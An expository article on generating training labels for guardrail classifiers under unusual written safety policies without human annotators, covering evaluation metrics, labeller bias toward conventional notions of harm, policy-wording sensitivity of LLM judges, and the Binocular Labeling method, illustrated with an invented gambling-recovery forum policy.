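# Producing training labels for unusual safety policies without human annotators

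## Guardrail classifiers, written policies and the labels they learn from

A guardrail model is a classifier that decides whether text violates a policy, a written set of rules for what content is allowed. The text may be a request to a language model, the model's reply, a record of an AI agent's tool use, or a social media post. Based on the classifier's decision, the operator's software blocks the text, lets it through or sends it to a person. Because the check runs on every message, operators want guardrail models that are fast and cheap as well as accurate.

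Operators need very different rules. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) mentions a personnel chatbot that must prohibit discrimination in hiring, a financial adviser that must enforce regulatory disclaimers and an educational platform that must filter material unsuitable for its pupils' age. Operators may also need rules about behaviour that is not on any standard list of harms, such as offering refunds. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) cites Air Canada, which was held legally liable for refunds its chatbot had offered by mistake.

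A guardrail model learns from examples. In its full form a training example is a triplet of policy, item and label, where the label is the verdict attached to that item under that policy. Write $p$ for the policy, $x$ for the item, $y$ for the label and $\theta$ for the model's adjustable parameters. The basic training objective that Hoover and colleagues use is then to minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(p,x,y)}\left[\log P_\theta(y \mid p, x)\right].$$

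Training adjusts the parameters until the model gives high probability to the recorded labels. The formula includes the verdict that a person or system recorded, but not what the policy means. Scattered labelling errors partly cancel over many examples, but if the errors all lean the same way, the model learns them as if they were part of the policy.

### Kinds of guardrail model

A fixed-category model, like Meta's Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma, works from one built-in list of harms, such as hate speech, violence and sexual content. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a traditional classifier never receives the policy itself. People apply the policy to thousands of examples, and the classifier has to infer the rules from what the flagged examples share and how they differ from the rest. Its builders need examples labeled under a single policy, and when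 that policy changes, they need new labels and have to retrain the classifier.

A policy-following model receives the policy as text with each item and is meant to apply it, so an operator can change the rules by editing a document. DynaGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are two examples. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) want such models because an AI agent that sends a document may be doing its job in one application and breaking a rule in another. The training data must span many policies. It should also include items whose label changes with the policy, since otherwise the model could score well in training while ignoring the policy text. Hoover and colleagues built 40,000 policies for this purpose from a bank of about 5,000 rules.

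Some guardrail models combine the two designs. *SingGuard* (2026) has a default list of more than 80 fine-grained risk types, and *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) also has a built-in list. Operators can narrow, extend or replace either list when they run the model.

The remaining option is a classifier trained for one policy. It needs many labels, but only under that policy. At TikTok, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance*, trained a separate classifier for each kind of problem video, such as clickbait, on between one and five million videos that people had labelled. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, argue for small single-policy classifiers on the grounds that policy-following models are larger, slower and less accurate on any given policy. They were proposing a way to build such classifiers, so one might discount the claim a little.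 But OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its own policy-following model, gpt-oss-safeguard, when it reasons directly from the policy. An operator who wants the best accuracy on one unusual policy therefore still needs several thousand correct labels.

### Unconventional policies

An unconventional policy is one whose verdicts depart from common notions of harm. It can forbid content that is usually allowed, allow content that is usually flagged, or define its terms in an unusual way. For example, a hate-speech policy can use familiar wording but reach unfamiliar verdicts because its list of protected groups is unusual.

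A policy can be new without being unconventional. Suppose a company's first policy forbids threats of violence. No labelled data exists under that exact wording, but data made under other policies against threats will mostly carry over, and a labeller that skims the text and falls back on common sense will mostly be right. With an unconventional policy, the same labeller will be wrong in a consistent direction. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) warn in *CoPE* that a model can succeed on a vague policy through cultural intuition, without interpreting the text at all.

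*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that unfamiliar terms in themselves make a policy harder to apply. The researchers wrote policies with interacting rules for 1,000 conversations, then rewrote each policy in invented vocabulary while keeping the structure of the rules. GPT-5.5 identified exactly the right set of violated rules in 35.3% of cases before the rewriting and 12.9% after it. The scoring is strict, since the policies average about twenty rules and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong, so the drop is more informative than either number.

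An invented case will serve as a running example. A forum for people recovering from gambling addiction has the following policy.

1. A post is a violation if it names a betting site, even in news or in a warning.
2. A post is a violation if it states betting odds, even in news or in a warning.
3. Members may insult each other.
4. A moderator may name a betting site in a warning about fraud.

The group might have this policy because a site's name can set off a relapse in any context, while blunt confrontation is part of how the group works. Whether the policy is wise does not matter here. The table shows the policy's label for each of four short posts ("Betlark" is an invented site), alongside the label a conventional harm classifier would probably give.

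| Author | Post | Forum policy | Conventional classifier, probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | "The regulator fined Betlark this morning. About time." | Violation: names a site | No violation |
| Member | "City were 7 to 2 last night and I didn't bet. Day 90." | Violation: states odds | No violation |
| Member | "You're a pathetic liar and everyone in this thread knows it." | No violation | Violation: harassment |
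| Moderator | "Fraud warning: a fake Betlark page is stealing card details." | No violation: moderator's exception | No violation |

The two columns agree only on the moderator's warning, and only by coincidence. If an ordinary member had posted the same words, the post would violate the forum policy, but the conventional classifier would still pass it. The item must therefore record who wrote the post so that it can be labelled correctly. The forum policy forbids some posts that are usually considered harmless and allows some that are usually flagged. It would also redefine a term if it said that "betting site" includes share-trading apps.

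### How people label, and how to measure the result

Ordinary human annotation starts with a guideline, which is the policy expanded with definitions and worked examples. TikTok's guidelines often contain dozens of items and run to tens of thousands of words. Raters then train on the guideline. According to Meta's *How review teams are trained*, the company's content reviewers get at least 80 hours of training with a live instructor, then practice in a simulated review system.

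The next step is to calibrate the annotators. For *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of moderation on images and text, annotators first labelled a shared pilot set separately, then discussed their disagreements with an adjudicator and sharpened the definitions before the main labelling began. Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI held regular sessions on boundary cases, the items close to the line a policy draws, and rewrote the instructions after each session (*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, 2022). *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) calls this kind of work prescriptive annotation. Raters apply one written view in place of their own, so a disagreement means that somebody misapplied the guideline or that the guideline is inadequate. Labelling under the forum policy has to be prescriptive because a rater's own feeling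 about insults is irrelevant.

Two measures recur in this work. F1 compares verdicts with an answer key. Let $TP$ be the violations correctly flagged, $FP$ the harmless items wrongly flagged and $FN$ the violations missed. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations, recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

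In the table above, the conventional classifier wrongly flags one post and misses both violations, so its F1 is zero even though it classifies one of the four posts correctly. In a less artificial test, Feng and colleagues ran the fixed-category model Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B on DynaBench, the test set of custom policies that accompanies DynaGuard. Everything the model flagged was a violation (100% precision), but it caught only 2.25% of the violations (recall). The plain average of precision and recall is about 51%, while F1 is 4.4%. DynaGuard-8B reached an F1 of 77.3% on the same test, but it had the advantage of training on the companion training set.

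F1 is also less misleading than the agreement rate when violations are rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled prompts, so a rater who marked every prompt harmless without reading it would agree with a careful auditor 99.96% of the time. For each category, they therefore audited ten items that raters had labelled as undesired and ten that the current model rated as likely to be undesired, then computed F1 by treating the auditor's labels as correct.

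Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers when neither is the answer key. It subtracts the agreement they would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected if each labelled at random while keeping their own rate of violations. Suppose two raters read 100 posts and each flags ten. They agree on five of the flagged posts and on 85 unflagged ones, so $p_o = 0.90$. By chance they would agree on $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$, which gives $\kappa = 0.08/0.18 \approx 0.44$. Ninety per cent agreement turns out to be rather weak. Compare a study of German TikTok comments by Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, in which an expert agreed with the majority of crowd workers on 88.3% of items. That is slightly lower, yet kappa was 0.73, because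 hostile comments were more common in the sample and chance explained less of the agreement.

Kappa doesn't measure whether the labellers are right. Two raters can agree perfectly and both be wrong, for example if they both excuse the news item about Betlark because news seems harmless.

### Why human annotation fits unusual policies badly

Unconventional policies usually have no existing training data. Markov and colleagues could not find suitable public datasets even for self-harm, and had GPT-3 write their first examples. A forum that forbids naming betting sites will find no data that labels such mentions, and data labelled for harassment would teach its classifier the opposite of rule 3.

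Raters are slow to retrain, and experience may make retraining harder, since someone who has spent two years removing insults must now leave them up. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) observes that people read policies differently and that some moderators take longer than others to absorb a change. It claims that labelling with GPT-4 cuts the time it takes to revise a policy from months to hours, but offers no measurements.

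Each policy edit also means that old labels may be wrong. If the forum's administrators decide that members may name a site they have just blocked, someone has to recheck every stored post that names a site. Builders of policy-following models face this problem on a larger scale because they need labels for the same items under many policies.

Hakimi and colleagues paid about $0.083 per human label, against $0.001 for a label from GPT-5.2. At the human rate, labeling ten thousand posts under one policy would cost $830, which many operators could afford, but labeling them under twenty variants of the policy would cost $16,600. That rate is for crowd workers answering two yes-or-no questions about short comments, not for specialists with 80 hours of training. Budgets already limit how carefully people label. *ChineseHarm-Bench* (2025), a dataset of harmful Chinese text, calibrated three professional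 annotators over three rounds but dropped the idea of having several people label each item, for lack of money and time.

Annotation can also harm the people who do it. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company. About a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and those who saw distressing material daily scored worse on distress and secondary trauma than those who saw it less often. The survey was taken at one time, so it cannot establish that the exposure caused the distress, but the pattern matches earlier findings. *When Testing AI Tests Us* extends the concern to people who provoke AI models into producing harmful output and then document it. This is a strong reason to avoid human annotators for policies about violence or child abuse, but a weak one for the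 forum policy, because few people outside the forum would find a list of betting odds disturbing.

Human labels can also be unreliable. In a pilot by Hakimi and colleagues, raters judged hostility to immigrants with a single overall question, and their Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two raters, was only 0.175. Chen and colleagues list low accuracy and consistency among the faults of manual labelling at TikTok, and their automated labellers reduced human labour by 27% to 85%, depending on the issue. But automatic labellers also have failings, which are worst where a policy departs from common sense.

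### What "without human annotation" can mean

Authors use "without human annotators" and similar phrases for methods that involve quite different amounts of human work. In every case people still decide what the policy should be, but their part in producing the labels that train the student, the final guardrail model, varies.

Strictly speaking, no person labels any training item. Mazza and Levi give their system a description of the task and a few unlabelled examples, and language models write the training items and check the labels "without manual annotation". People did verify or label the test sets, which are needed to tell whether the student model works.

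"Without human annotators" can also mean, more loosely, that people review only disputed items. A labeller judges each item in two different ways, and a person settles the items on which the verdicts differ. CoPE, a policy-following model from the company Zentropi, got its training labels largely this way. The reviewers' workload depends on how often the verdicts differ, and they never see an error that both verdicts share.

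The third possibility is a human audit, in which people check a small sample of the automatically labelled data. Hoover and colleagues had three annotators check 743 of the harder DynaBench training examples, and the automatic labels agreed with theirs at a kappa of 0.85. Such an audit estimates the quality of the labels but corrects at most the items in the sample. People can also label a sample first, to help choose the models that will label the training data. For *LionGuard 2* (2025), a moderation classifier adapted to local languages, researchers compared six language models with six human annotators, picked the three models that matched the people best, and had those three label the whole training set.

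## Why automatic labels go wrong when a policy is unusual

The obvious way to label posts without annotators is to give a strong language model the policy and a post, ask for a verdict, and store the answer as the label. Under the forum policy, the label can be wrong for several reasons that need different remedies. The model may apply its own idea of harm instead of the policy, or its answer may depend on how the administrators happened to word a rule. The policy may not settle the case, or the verdict may depend on a fact that is not in the post.

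### The labeller's own idea of harm

Safety training gives a language model unwritten dispositions about what counts as harmful. On the forum, a labeller that relies on these dispositions will make the same mistakes as the conventional classifier, flagging the insult and passing the news about Betlark. This can happen even if the labeller has the policy, because it can cite rule 1 and then reason that the rule must be aimed at advertising.

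In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three small Qwen models) label replies about drugs, weapons and banned substances from BeaverTails, a public dataset of prompts and model replies. The prompt included no written policy and asked only for "safe" or "unsafe". Every pair of models disagreed on between 10% and 20% of the items. The researchers distinguish three sources of such disagreement: labellers misunderstand the task, the policy is ambiguous, or labellers hold different values. Because these models had no policy to follow, the 10–20% measures how far their defaults differ. Some of the disagreement may come from models that judged the user's question instead of the reply, since the prompt didn't say that the label should cover only the reply.

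To find out what drove each labeller's verdicts, the researchers fitted a small, readable model to them. An encoder marks which of 483 concepts, such as "weaponry" or "drug acquisition", appear in a text. A logistic regression with non-negative weights then adds up the weights of the marked concepts and predicts "unsafe" when the total is high enough. This reproduced 73% to 82% of the five models' labels on the BeaverTails items, so much of what the labellers did looks like a tally of risky topics. The fit is far from complete, and a version built from and/or rules missed between a fifth and a half of the "unsafe" verdicts. But a labeller that works even partly this way will do badly on the forum, where a line of betting odds contains almost none of the concepts it would count.

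The defaults also differ between developers. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to state their own rules for 45 categories of harm, then sorted the answers into absolute refusals, refusals with stated conditions, rules that also depend on framing, and answers too vague to test. All four models gave the same type of rule in only five categories (11%), mostly ones on which society broadly agrees. The models also often broke their stated rules. Llama-3.3-70B followed its rules about a quarter of the time, and o4-mini, the most consistent, did so 80% of the time. Mittal studied refusals, not labelling, and one of the four models also classified the rules. Still, "convention" evidently covers several overlapping defaults. They probably overlap most on matters like open abuse, which is where rule 3 asks a labeller to go against them.

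### Wording that does not change the policy

Suppose the administrators move the moderators' exception from the end of the policy to the top. The policy's meaning hasn't changed, so no label should change. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tests whether this holds for judges, which are language models that read a written policy and a record of an AI agent's actions and return "safe" or "unsafe". The base policy has six grounds for "unsafe": helping with illegal activity, facilitating fraud, giving instructions that enable harm, sharing user data without authorisation, failing to refuse a clearly unethical request, and taking a consequential action that the user did not verify.

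The researchers rewrote this policy in three ways meant to preserve its meaning: changing the syntax (active to passive, or reordered clauses), substituting synonyms ("must not" becomes "is prohibited from"), and moving exceptions to the front. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points: the force of the obligation, its scope, its exceptions, who bears the burden of proof, the default verdict when in doubt, and the implied severity threshold. A rewrite was certified equivalent only if all three annotators found all six preserved. On the first attempt, 97% passed, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed too.

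A judge can give different answers to an identical prompt, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make its output repeatable. The researchers therefore ran each original prompt three times and measured how often two runs disagreed. For a rewrite $T$, the excess flip rate is

$$\Delta_{\text{flip}}(T)=P_{\text{flip}}(T)-P_{\text{jitter}},$$

where $P_{\text{flip}}(T)$ is the probability that the verdict changes when $T$ replaces the original policy, and $P_{\text{jitter}}$ the probability that two runs under the original policy disagree. Without the subtraction GPT-5.4-mini would have looked the least stable judge of the four in the main study. Most of its flips were plain noise.

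A judge that ignored the policy would have an excess flip rate of zero, so the test also needs policy changes that should affect the judgments. The researchers therefore wrote a strict and a lenient version of the policy, both covering the same six grounds. The strict version uses phrases like "no exceptions" and makes "unsafe" the default in case of doubt, while the lenient one requires clear and significant violations and favours "safe". They also made two smaller, intermediate changes, softening "must not" to "should avoid" and describing safe conduct before unsafe conduct.

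The study used 300 agent records from the benchmark ASSEBench and 200 from another benchmark, R-Judge. ASSEBench has two human labels for each record, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. The researchers called a record clear if its two labels agreed and ambiguous if they differed, and sampled 150 of each. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500 records, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged 200 each, and Gemini 3 Flash judged 300, of which 245 gave usable results. The researchers gave every judge the strict and lenient policies with 200 ASSEBench records. A revised version of the study adds judgments of 200 records by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model.

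| Judge | Rerun noise | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, exception moved | Flips, strict to lenient | Policy Invariance Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% | 0.03 to 0.41 |
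| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% | 0.54 |

The headline figure is that rewriting a policy without changing its meaning flips up to 9.1% of verdicts above noise. That is DeepSeek's result when the exception was moved. Gemini's rate for a change of syntax was higher, at 10.4%. The judges do also respond to what the policy requires. Moving from the strict to the lenient policy flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts for the four smaller judges, and only one of those 398 flips went the wrong way.

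In Weng and colleagues' results, changing a policy from strict to lenient moved several times as many verdicts as any rewrite that kept the meaning. This doesn't support their conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength", though the conclusion holds up better for smaller real changes. Softening "must not" to "should avoid" changed DeepSeek's verdicts by less than its noise, while moving an exception without altering it produced the 9.1%. In one record, an agent had republished public-health material from a website, and both human labels were "safe". DeepSeek also returned "safe" in all three runs under the original policy, but under the synonym rewrite it returned "unsafe" on the grounds that the agent had not verified its right to use copyrighted content.

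Some of these flips may be justified because the rewrite slightly changed the policy's meaning. In the researchers' example of a synonym rewrite, "private information" becomes "confidential data" and "authorization" becomes "consent", and a careful lawyer would not treat either pair as identical. The annotators also judged that 30% of the rewrites designed to change the meaning were fully equivalent to the original, so either those rewrites often failed to change it or the certification lets small differences through.

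#### Flips on clear cases and the invariance score

The third result is that between 18% and 43% of each smaller judge's flips came from equivalent rewrites of the policy on clear records. The researchers call these flips unreasonable because neither the wording nor the case gives a reason to flip. They treat the range as an upper bound, because one rewrite puts an exception first, which might draw attention to a different obligation. Without that rewrite, the range is 15% to 34%.

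These shares are hard to interpret because, unlike the excess flip rate, they include rerun noise. Three of the five rewrites were certified equivalent, and two thirds of the ASSEBench records were clear for the judges tested on 200 records. If a judge's flips were pure noise, scattered evenly, $\tfrac{3}{5}\times\tfrac{2}{3}=40\%$ of them would count as unreasonable. The excess flip rate on clear records alone is a better measure, and it was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku, 3.7% for DeepSeek and 6.5% for Gemini. All four rates are statistically significant, so wording does change verdicts on clear records, but only on a few percent of them.

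The Policy Invariance Score combines the three tests:

$$\text{PIS}=\max\Bigl(0,\;1-5\,\bigl(0.4\,[\Delta]_+ + 0.3\,(1-R)+0.3\,U\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Here $[\Delta]_+$ is the excess flip rate over all equivalent rewrites, with negative values set to zero. $R$ is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go in the expected direction, and $U$ is the share of flips that are unreasonable. A perfect judge scores 1. For GPT-5.4-mini, the bracket is about 0.061, which gives a score of 0.70. The researchers chose the weights by judgement and set the factor of 5 so that the worst result would score near zero.

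The observed range, 0.03 to 0.70, exaggerates how much the judges differ in how they handle policies. Gemini often returned malformed output, and it scores 0.03 only if every such failure counts as a flip. If those failures are excluded, Gemini scores 0.41 and DeepSeek becomes the lowest at 0.28. When Weng and colleagues queried the models again later, DeepSeek scored 0.48. The ranking also changed with a second base policy, built from ASSEBench's own risk categories. DeepSeek came out slightly ahead of GPT-5.4-mini, whose sensitivity to rewording went from the lowest among the judges to the highest, at 6.1%. An operator choosing a labeller cannot assume that someone else's ranking will hold for the forum policy.

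GPT-5.6 Sol's middling score seems to reflect noise, with no detectable sensitivity to wording. Rewording flipped no more of its verdicts than a plain rerun did, and all 118 of its strict-to-lenient flips went in the right direction. The researchers still class it as fragile because 31% of its flips were unreasonable, which accounts for the whole deduction from its score. But 31% is less than evenly scattered noise would produce on its sample. One model tested on one policy is too little evidence to infer that scale removes the problem, though an operator who can afford a frontier labeller has less reason to worry about phrasing.

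#### How far this carries over to labelling

The study tested judges of agent behaviour, not labellers of training data. In both tasks a model receives a policy and an item and returns one of two verdicts, so labellers should also be somewhat sensitive to wording. The rates are less likely to carry over. Agent records run to several hundred words and leave room for competing interpretations, while a forum post may be one line. But real operators' policies can be far longer than six clauses and have many more exceptions, and the placement of exceptions was the weak point for two of the judges.

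The bigger gap for unusual policies is that no judge had to pass something it would normally flag. All six grounds in the base policy match what safety training already teaches, and the strict and lenient versions only raise or lower the threshold. Invariance also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A labeller that flags every insult, however the administrators phrase rule 3, is wrong on all of those posts but has an excess flip rate of zero on them.

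### Cases the policy leaves open

The forum policy does not say whether a transparent description of a betting site counts as naming it, as when a member writes, "The one with the green logo got me again." It also does not say whether odds on something other than a sporting event count as betting odds, as when another member jokes that it is "evens" whether her brother relapses by Friday. A labeller that must answer "violation" or "no violation" fills these gaps with its general idea of harm.

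*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on annotation with codebooks (the social scientist's equivalent of a policy), gives three reasons why a model's label may differ from the reference label. The model may have failed to apply a clear rule, the codebook may not specify the relevant distinction, or the reference label may itself be doubtful. A better labeller helps only with the first. When the policy doesn't specify a distinction, somebody has to decide what it should say. An accuracy figure alone doesn't show which of the three reasons explains a disagreement.

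Human raters have trouble with the same gaps in instructions. Oesterling and colleagues also examined a dataset in which 123 people each rated 350 conversations between users and a chatbot. Some raters marked a reply unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing outright. Others objected to friendly follow-up questions on a harmful topic. Experts had labelled these replies safe, but the instructions did not say whether changing the subject was enough.

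Existing guardrail models leave similar questions open. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how such models treat reclaimed slurs, notes that WildGuard doesn't define its most relevant category, toxic language and hate speech. ShieldGemma's hate-speech policy mentions racial slurs but doesn't make clear how to treat their use among members of the targeted group. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a third label, "Controversial", for inputs whose classification may reasonably differ with context or policy. This label acknowledges the ambiguity, but the operator still has to decide how to handle those inputs.

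Rewriting the policy until the labels look right is an unreliable way to improve them. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 20 people repeatedly revised a labelling prompt without an answer key. After four or more rounds, only nine had improved the accuracy of the labels.

### Facts that are not in the text

A labeller cannot apply the moderators' exception without knowing who wrote the post. The other rules also need outside facts. A labeller that has never come across Betlark cannot be sure that it is a betting site rather than, say, a newspaper. "City were 7 to 2 last night" could conceivably give a score rather than betting odds, though the score would be very high.

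Two of the six grounds in the base policy of Weng and colleagues depend on what the user did. Whether an agent shared data improperly depends on what the user authorised, and whether it acted too freely depends on what the user verified. If the record omits the authorisation, the judge has to guess. In a related problem, some of the raters studied by Oesterling's team misunderstood which part of the conversation they were supposed to label, and labelled a harmless reply as harmful because the user's message was harmful.

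More capable models help with some of this, for instance by knowing more brand names, but no model can recover an author's role from a text that does not reveal it. Unless someone stores that role with the item, the model has to guess, and its guesses are unlikely to be neutral. A fraud warning from an unknown author reads like a public service, so the model will probably choose the conventional label, "no violation".

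### Direct evidence about contrary policies

All this makes it plausible that models mislabel items when a policy contradicts their training. Testing this would require items with reliable labels under such a policy, split into those where the policy agrees with convention and those where it differs. A labeller biased towards convention would make more mistakes on the second group. None of the studies above reports that comparison, and suitable test sets are scarce. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes a critical lack of benchmarks for policies that differ from a guardrail model's training.

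The closest experiment, from codebook annotation, is *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026), which separated three possible influences on a model's label: the usual meaning of the category's name, the written definition, and labelled examples in the prompt. It kept the example texts fixed and changed the definitions and the examples' labels independently, so that the two could conflict. Relabelling the examples redirected the models' predictions, and written definitions weakened this influence without eliminating it. The paper also cites earlier findings by Halterman and Keith that performance can change substantially when experimenters replace meaningful category names with generic ones, or pair names with the wrong definitions. Models therefore do not seem to work from the definitions alone. This suggests giving the forum's two verdicts neutral names, because models may interpret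 "unsafe" or "harmful" in the ordinary sense.

In one test, though, GPT-4o, by now an old model, largely obeyed instructions that contradicted its training. As a check on their method, Oesterling's team told it to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. The readable model fitted to the first set of labels used no weapons concepts, and the one fitted to the second used no drug concepts. However, each instruction was about as simple as it could be, a blanket exemption for one topic, and the researchers did not count how many individual labels were wrong. SafePyramid scores dropped when researchers replaced familiar terms with invented ones, which suggests that models do have trouble with unusual policies, but unfamiliar vocabulary also makes a policy harder to read, even if what it requires is ordinary.

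Current models probably follow a blunt contrary rule most of the time and make more mistakes when the rule is one clause among many or depends on an exception. Their error rate is unknown.

### Random error and error that leans towards convention

The sources of error matter less individually than the pattern of mistakes they leave in the data. Imagine a labeller that answers from convention with probability $w$ and otherwise applies the policy, with a random error rate of $\varepsilon$. Assume, for simplicity, that it always knows the conventional verdict. Its error rates on posts where policy and convention agree, and on posts where they differ, are then

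$$e_{\text{agree}}=(1-w)\,\varepsilon,\qquad e_{\text{differ}}=w+(1-w)\,\varepsilon,$$

and so $e_{\text{differ}}-e_{\text{agree}}=w$. The gap between the two rates is the lean. A single mistake can't reveal it, because with only two possible verdicts every mistake on a post of the second kind coincides with the conventional answer, whatever caused it.

Suppose policy and convention differ on 100 of 1,000 forum posts. A labeller with no lean and a random error rate of 5% makes about 50 mistakes, five of them among those 100 posts. Another labeller, with no random error but a lean of $w=0.4$, makes 40 mistakes, all among those 100. The second labeller is slightly more accurate overall, at 96% against 95%, but it mislabels 40% of the posts for which the forum needed its own classifier.

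Labelling each post several times helps only the first labeller. If its mistakes are independent, taking the majority of three labels for each post cuts its error rate from 5% to about 0.7%. If the second labeller follows convention instead of the policy on the same 40 posts each time, three labels are no better than one. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) makes a similar distinction in a simulation of labels for news events. In one condition, the codebook is complete and excludes violent events from the protest category, and the simulated model labels differ from the truth only by random noise. In the other, the codebook lacks that exclusion. The simulated human annotators are assumed never to misapply what they have read, so they count violent events as protests, and reducing random noise would not correct this error.

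Using several different models is more likely to help with errors caused by wording than with a lean towards convention. In the policy-invariance study, for every pair of judges, fewer than a fifth of the records that either judge flipped under equivalent rewrites were flipped by both. Wording errors are therefore largely specific to each model, and a vote should remove many of them. The models are more likely to share a lean towards convention, because developers train them on similar text and for similar notions of acceptable behaviour, though nobody seems to have measured how much of it they share.

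Errors can also lean in other directions. When Weng's team added irrelevant version numbers and audit notes to the policy, most of the verdicts that changed went from "safe" to "unsafe". This general drift towards strictness causes problems under any policy, but an operator can notice it from the number of flagged posts. A lean towards conventional ideas of harm is harder to notice because it produces both kinds of mistake. It flags insults, which the forum policy allows, and passes betting odds, which the policy bans, so the number of flagged posts can look about right. The labels will also seem sensible to anyone who checks them without the policy at hand. A student model trained on them would learn something closer to an ordinary harm classifier than to the forum policy.

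For this reason, the lean toward convention is the central problem in labelling under an unusual policy without annotators. Even a human audit can understate it. In a random sample of 100 posts from this forum, policy and convention would differ on about ten. The second labeller would get about four of those ten wrong, but the audit's summary would report 96% agreement.

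## Labelling the same content under two wordings of one policy

When a model gives a post different labels under two policy texts with the same meaning, the disagreement can point to a doubtful label. The policy may be unclear about that post, or the model may have been close to guessing. Either way, a person should review the post. Chakrabarti and colleagues used this principle to produce the training labels for CoPE, and call their method Binocular Labeling. People review the posts whose two labels differ, and matching labels become training labels without review.

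OpenAI described a forerunner of this method in a 2023 article. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI whom the company acknowledges in the article, is one of CoPE's two lead authors. In OpenAI's routine, policy experts label a small set of examples by hand, and GPT-4 labels the same examples without seeing their answers. The experts study the differences, ask GPT-4 to explain its labels and clarify the policy, then repeat the comparison until they are satisfied. Binocular Labeling replaces the experts' labels with the model's own labels under a second wording of the policy. Nobody has to label a set by hand first, so the comparison can cover far more posts, but it no longer includes labels produced independently of the model.

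### Deterministic policies

Chakrabarti and colleagues call a policy deterministic to the degree that independent readers applying it to the same posts reach the same verdicts. Their threshold is an F1 of at least 0.9 between human readers. F1 normally requires an answer key, but here either reader's verdicts can serve as the key, because swapping the readers only swaps false positives with false negatives, which F1 weights equally.

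This demand is meant to stop a student from falling back on cultural intuition. The policy doesn't have to be wise. It can protect an unusual list of groups or define violence oddly, as long as readers can tell what it requires. The forum's ban on betting odds would therefore qualify more easily than a conventional-sounding ban on "irresponsible talk about gambling".

Each CoPE policy defines its subject, lists what counts as a violation, lists the exceptions and gives borderline examples. The template on Zentropi's model card, *CoPE-A*, also has sections on defined terms and on how to read ambiguous language. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, had already recommended much of this from their experience with general-purpose models. When a hate-speech policy did not list the protected groups, models often left some out, such as gender,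 or added unintended ones, such as hobbyists. Willner and Chakrabarti concede that the resulting documents are laborious to write and can be hard for people to read.

The CoPE team also limited every policy to two verdicts and to English text. A verdict could depend only on what was explicit in the text, so no policy required the labeller to judge whether a claim was true or what the author intended. The forum's ban on naming sites fits these limits fairly well. The moderators' exception fits only if the software adds the author's role to the text of the post.

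An independent study, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), suggests that detailed definitions help. Three people and 13 models reclassified a set of texts after researchers revised the codebook to add clearer definitions, more explicit inclusions and exclusions, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement between the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Agreement with the people reached 0.54 to 0.64 for several recent models, but two small ones, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse under the longer instructions. The study covered only one classification task, and plenty of disagreement remained even with the improved codebook.

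### The procedure

For each subject, such as hate speech or drug sales, the team collected unlabelled posts from public sources and worked through the following loop.

1. They drafted a policy by hand.
2. They gave the draft to Claude 3 Opus and asked for a version in the most different words possible, with the same meaning, length, layout and style. They corrected the result lightly, fixing the formatting, simplifying overcomplicated sentences and replacing strange words.
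3. They had SafetyKit, a moderation tool running on GPT-4, label the posts under the reworded policy and then label the same posts again under the original. SafetyKit reasons through a custom policy in several passes and gives an explanation with each label.
4. They set aside the posts whose two labels matched and reviewed the rest. For each mismatch they kept whichever label was the more faithful reading of the original policy.
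5. They revised the original policy, using what they had learned from the mismatches and from SafetyKit's explanations, and went back to step 2.
6. They stopped when the F1 between the two sets of labels rose above 0.9, and adopted the latest version of the original as the final policy. People then compared the labels that SafetyKit had assigned under different versions of the policy and settled the remaining discrepancies.

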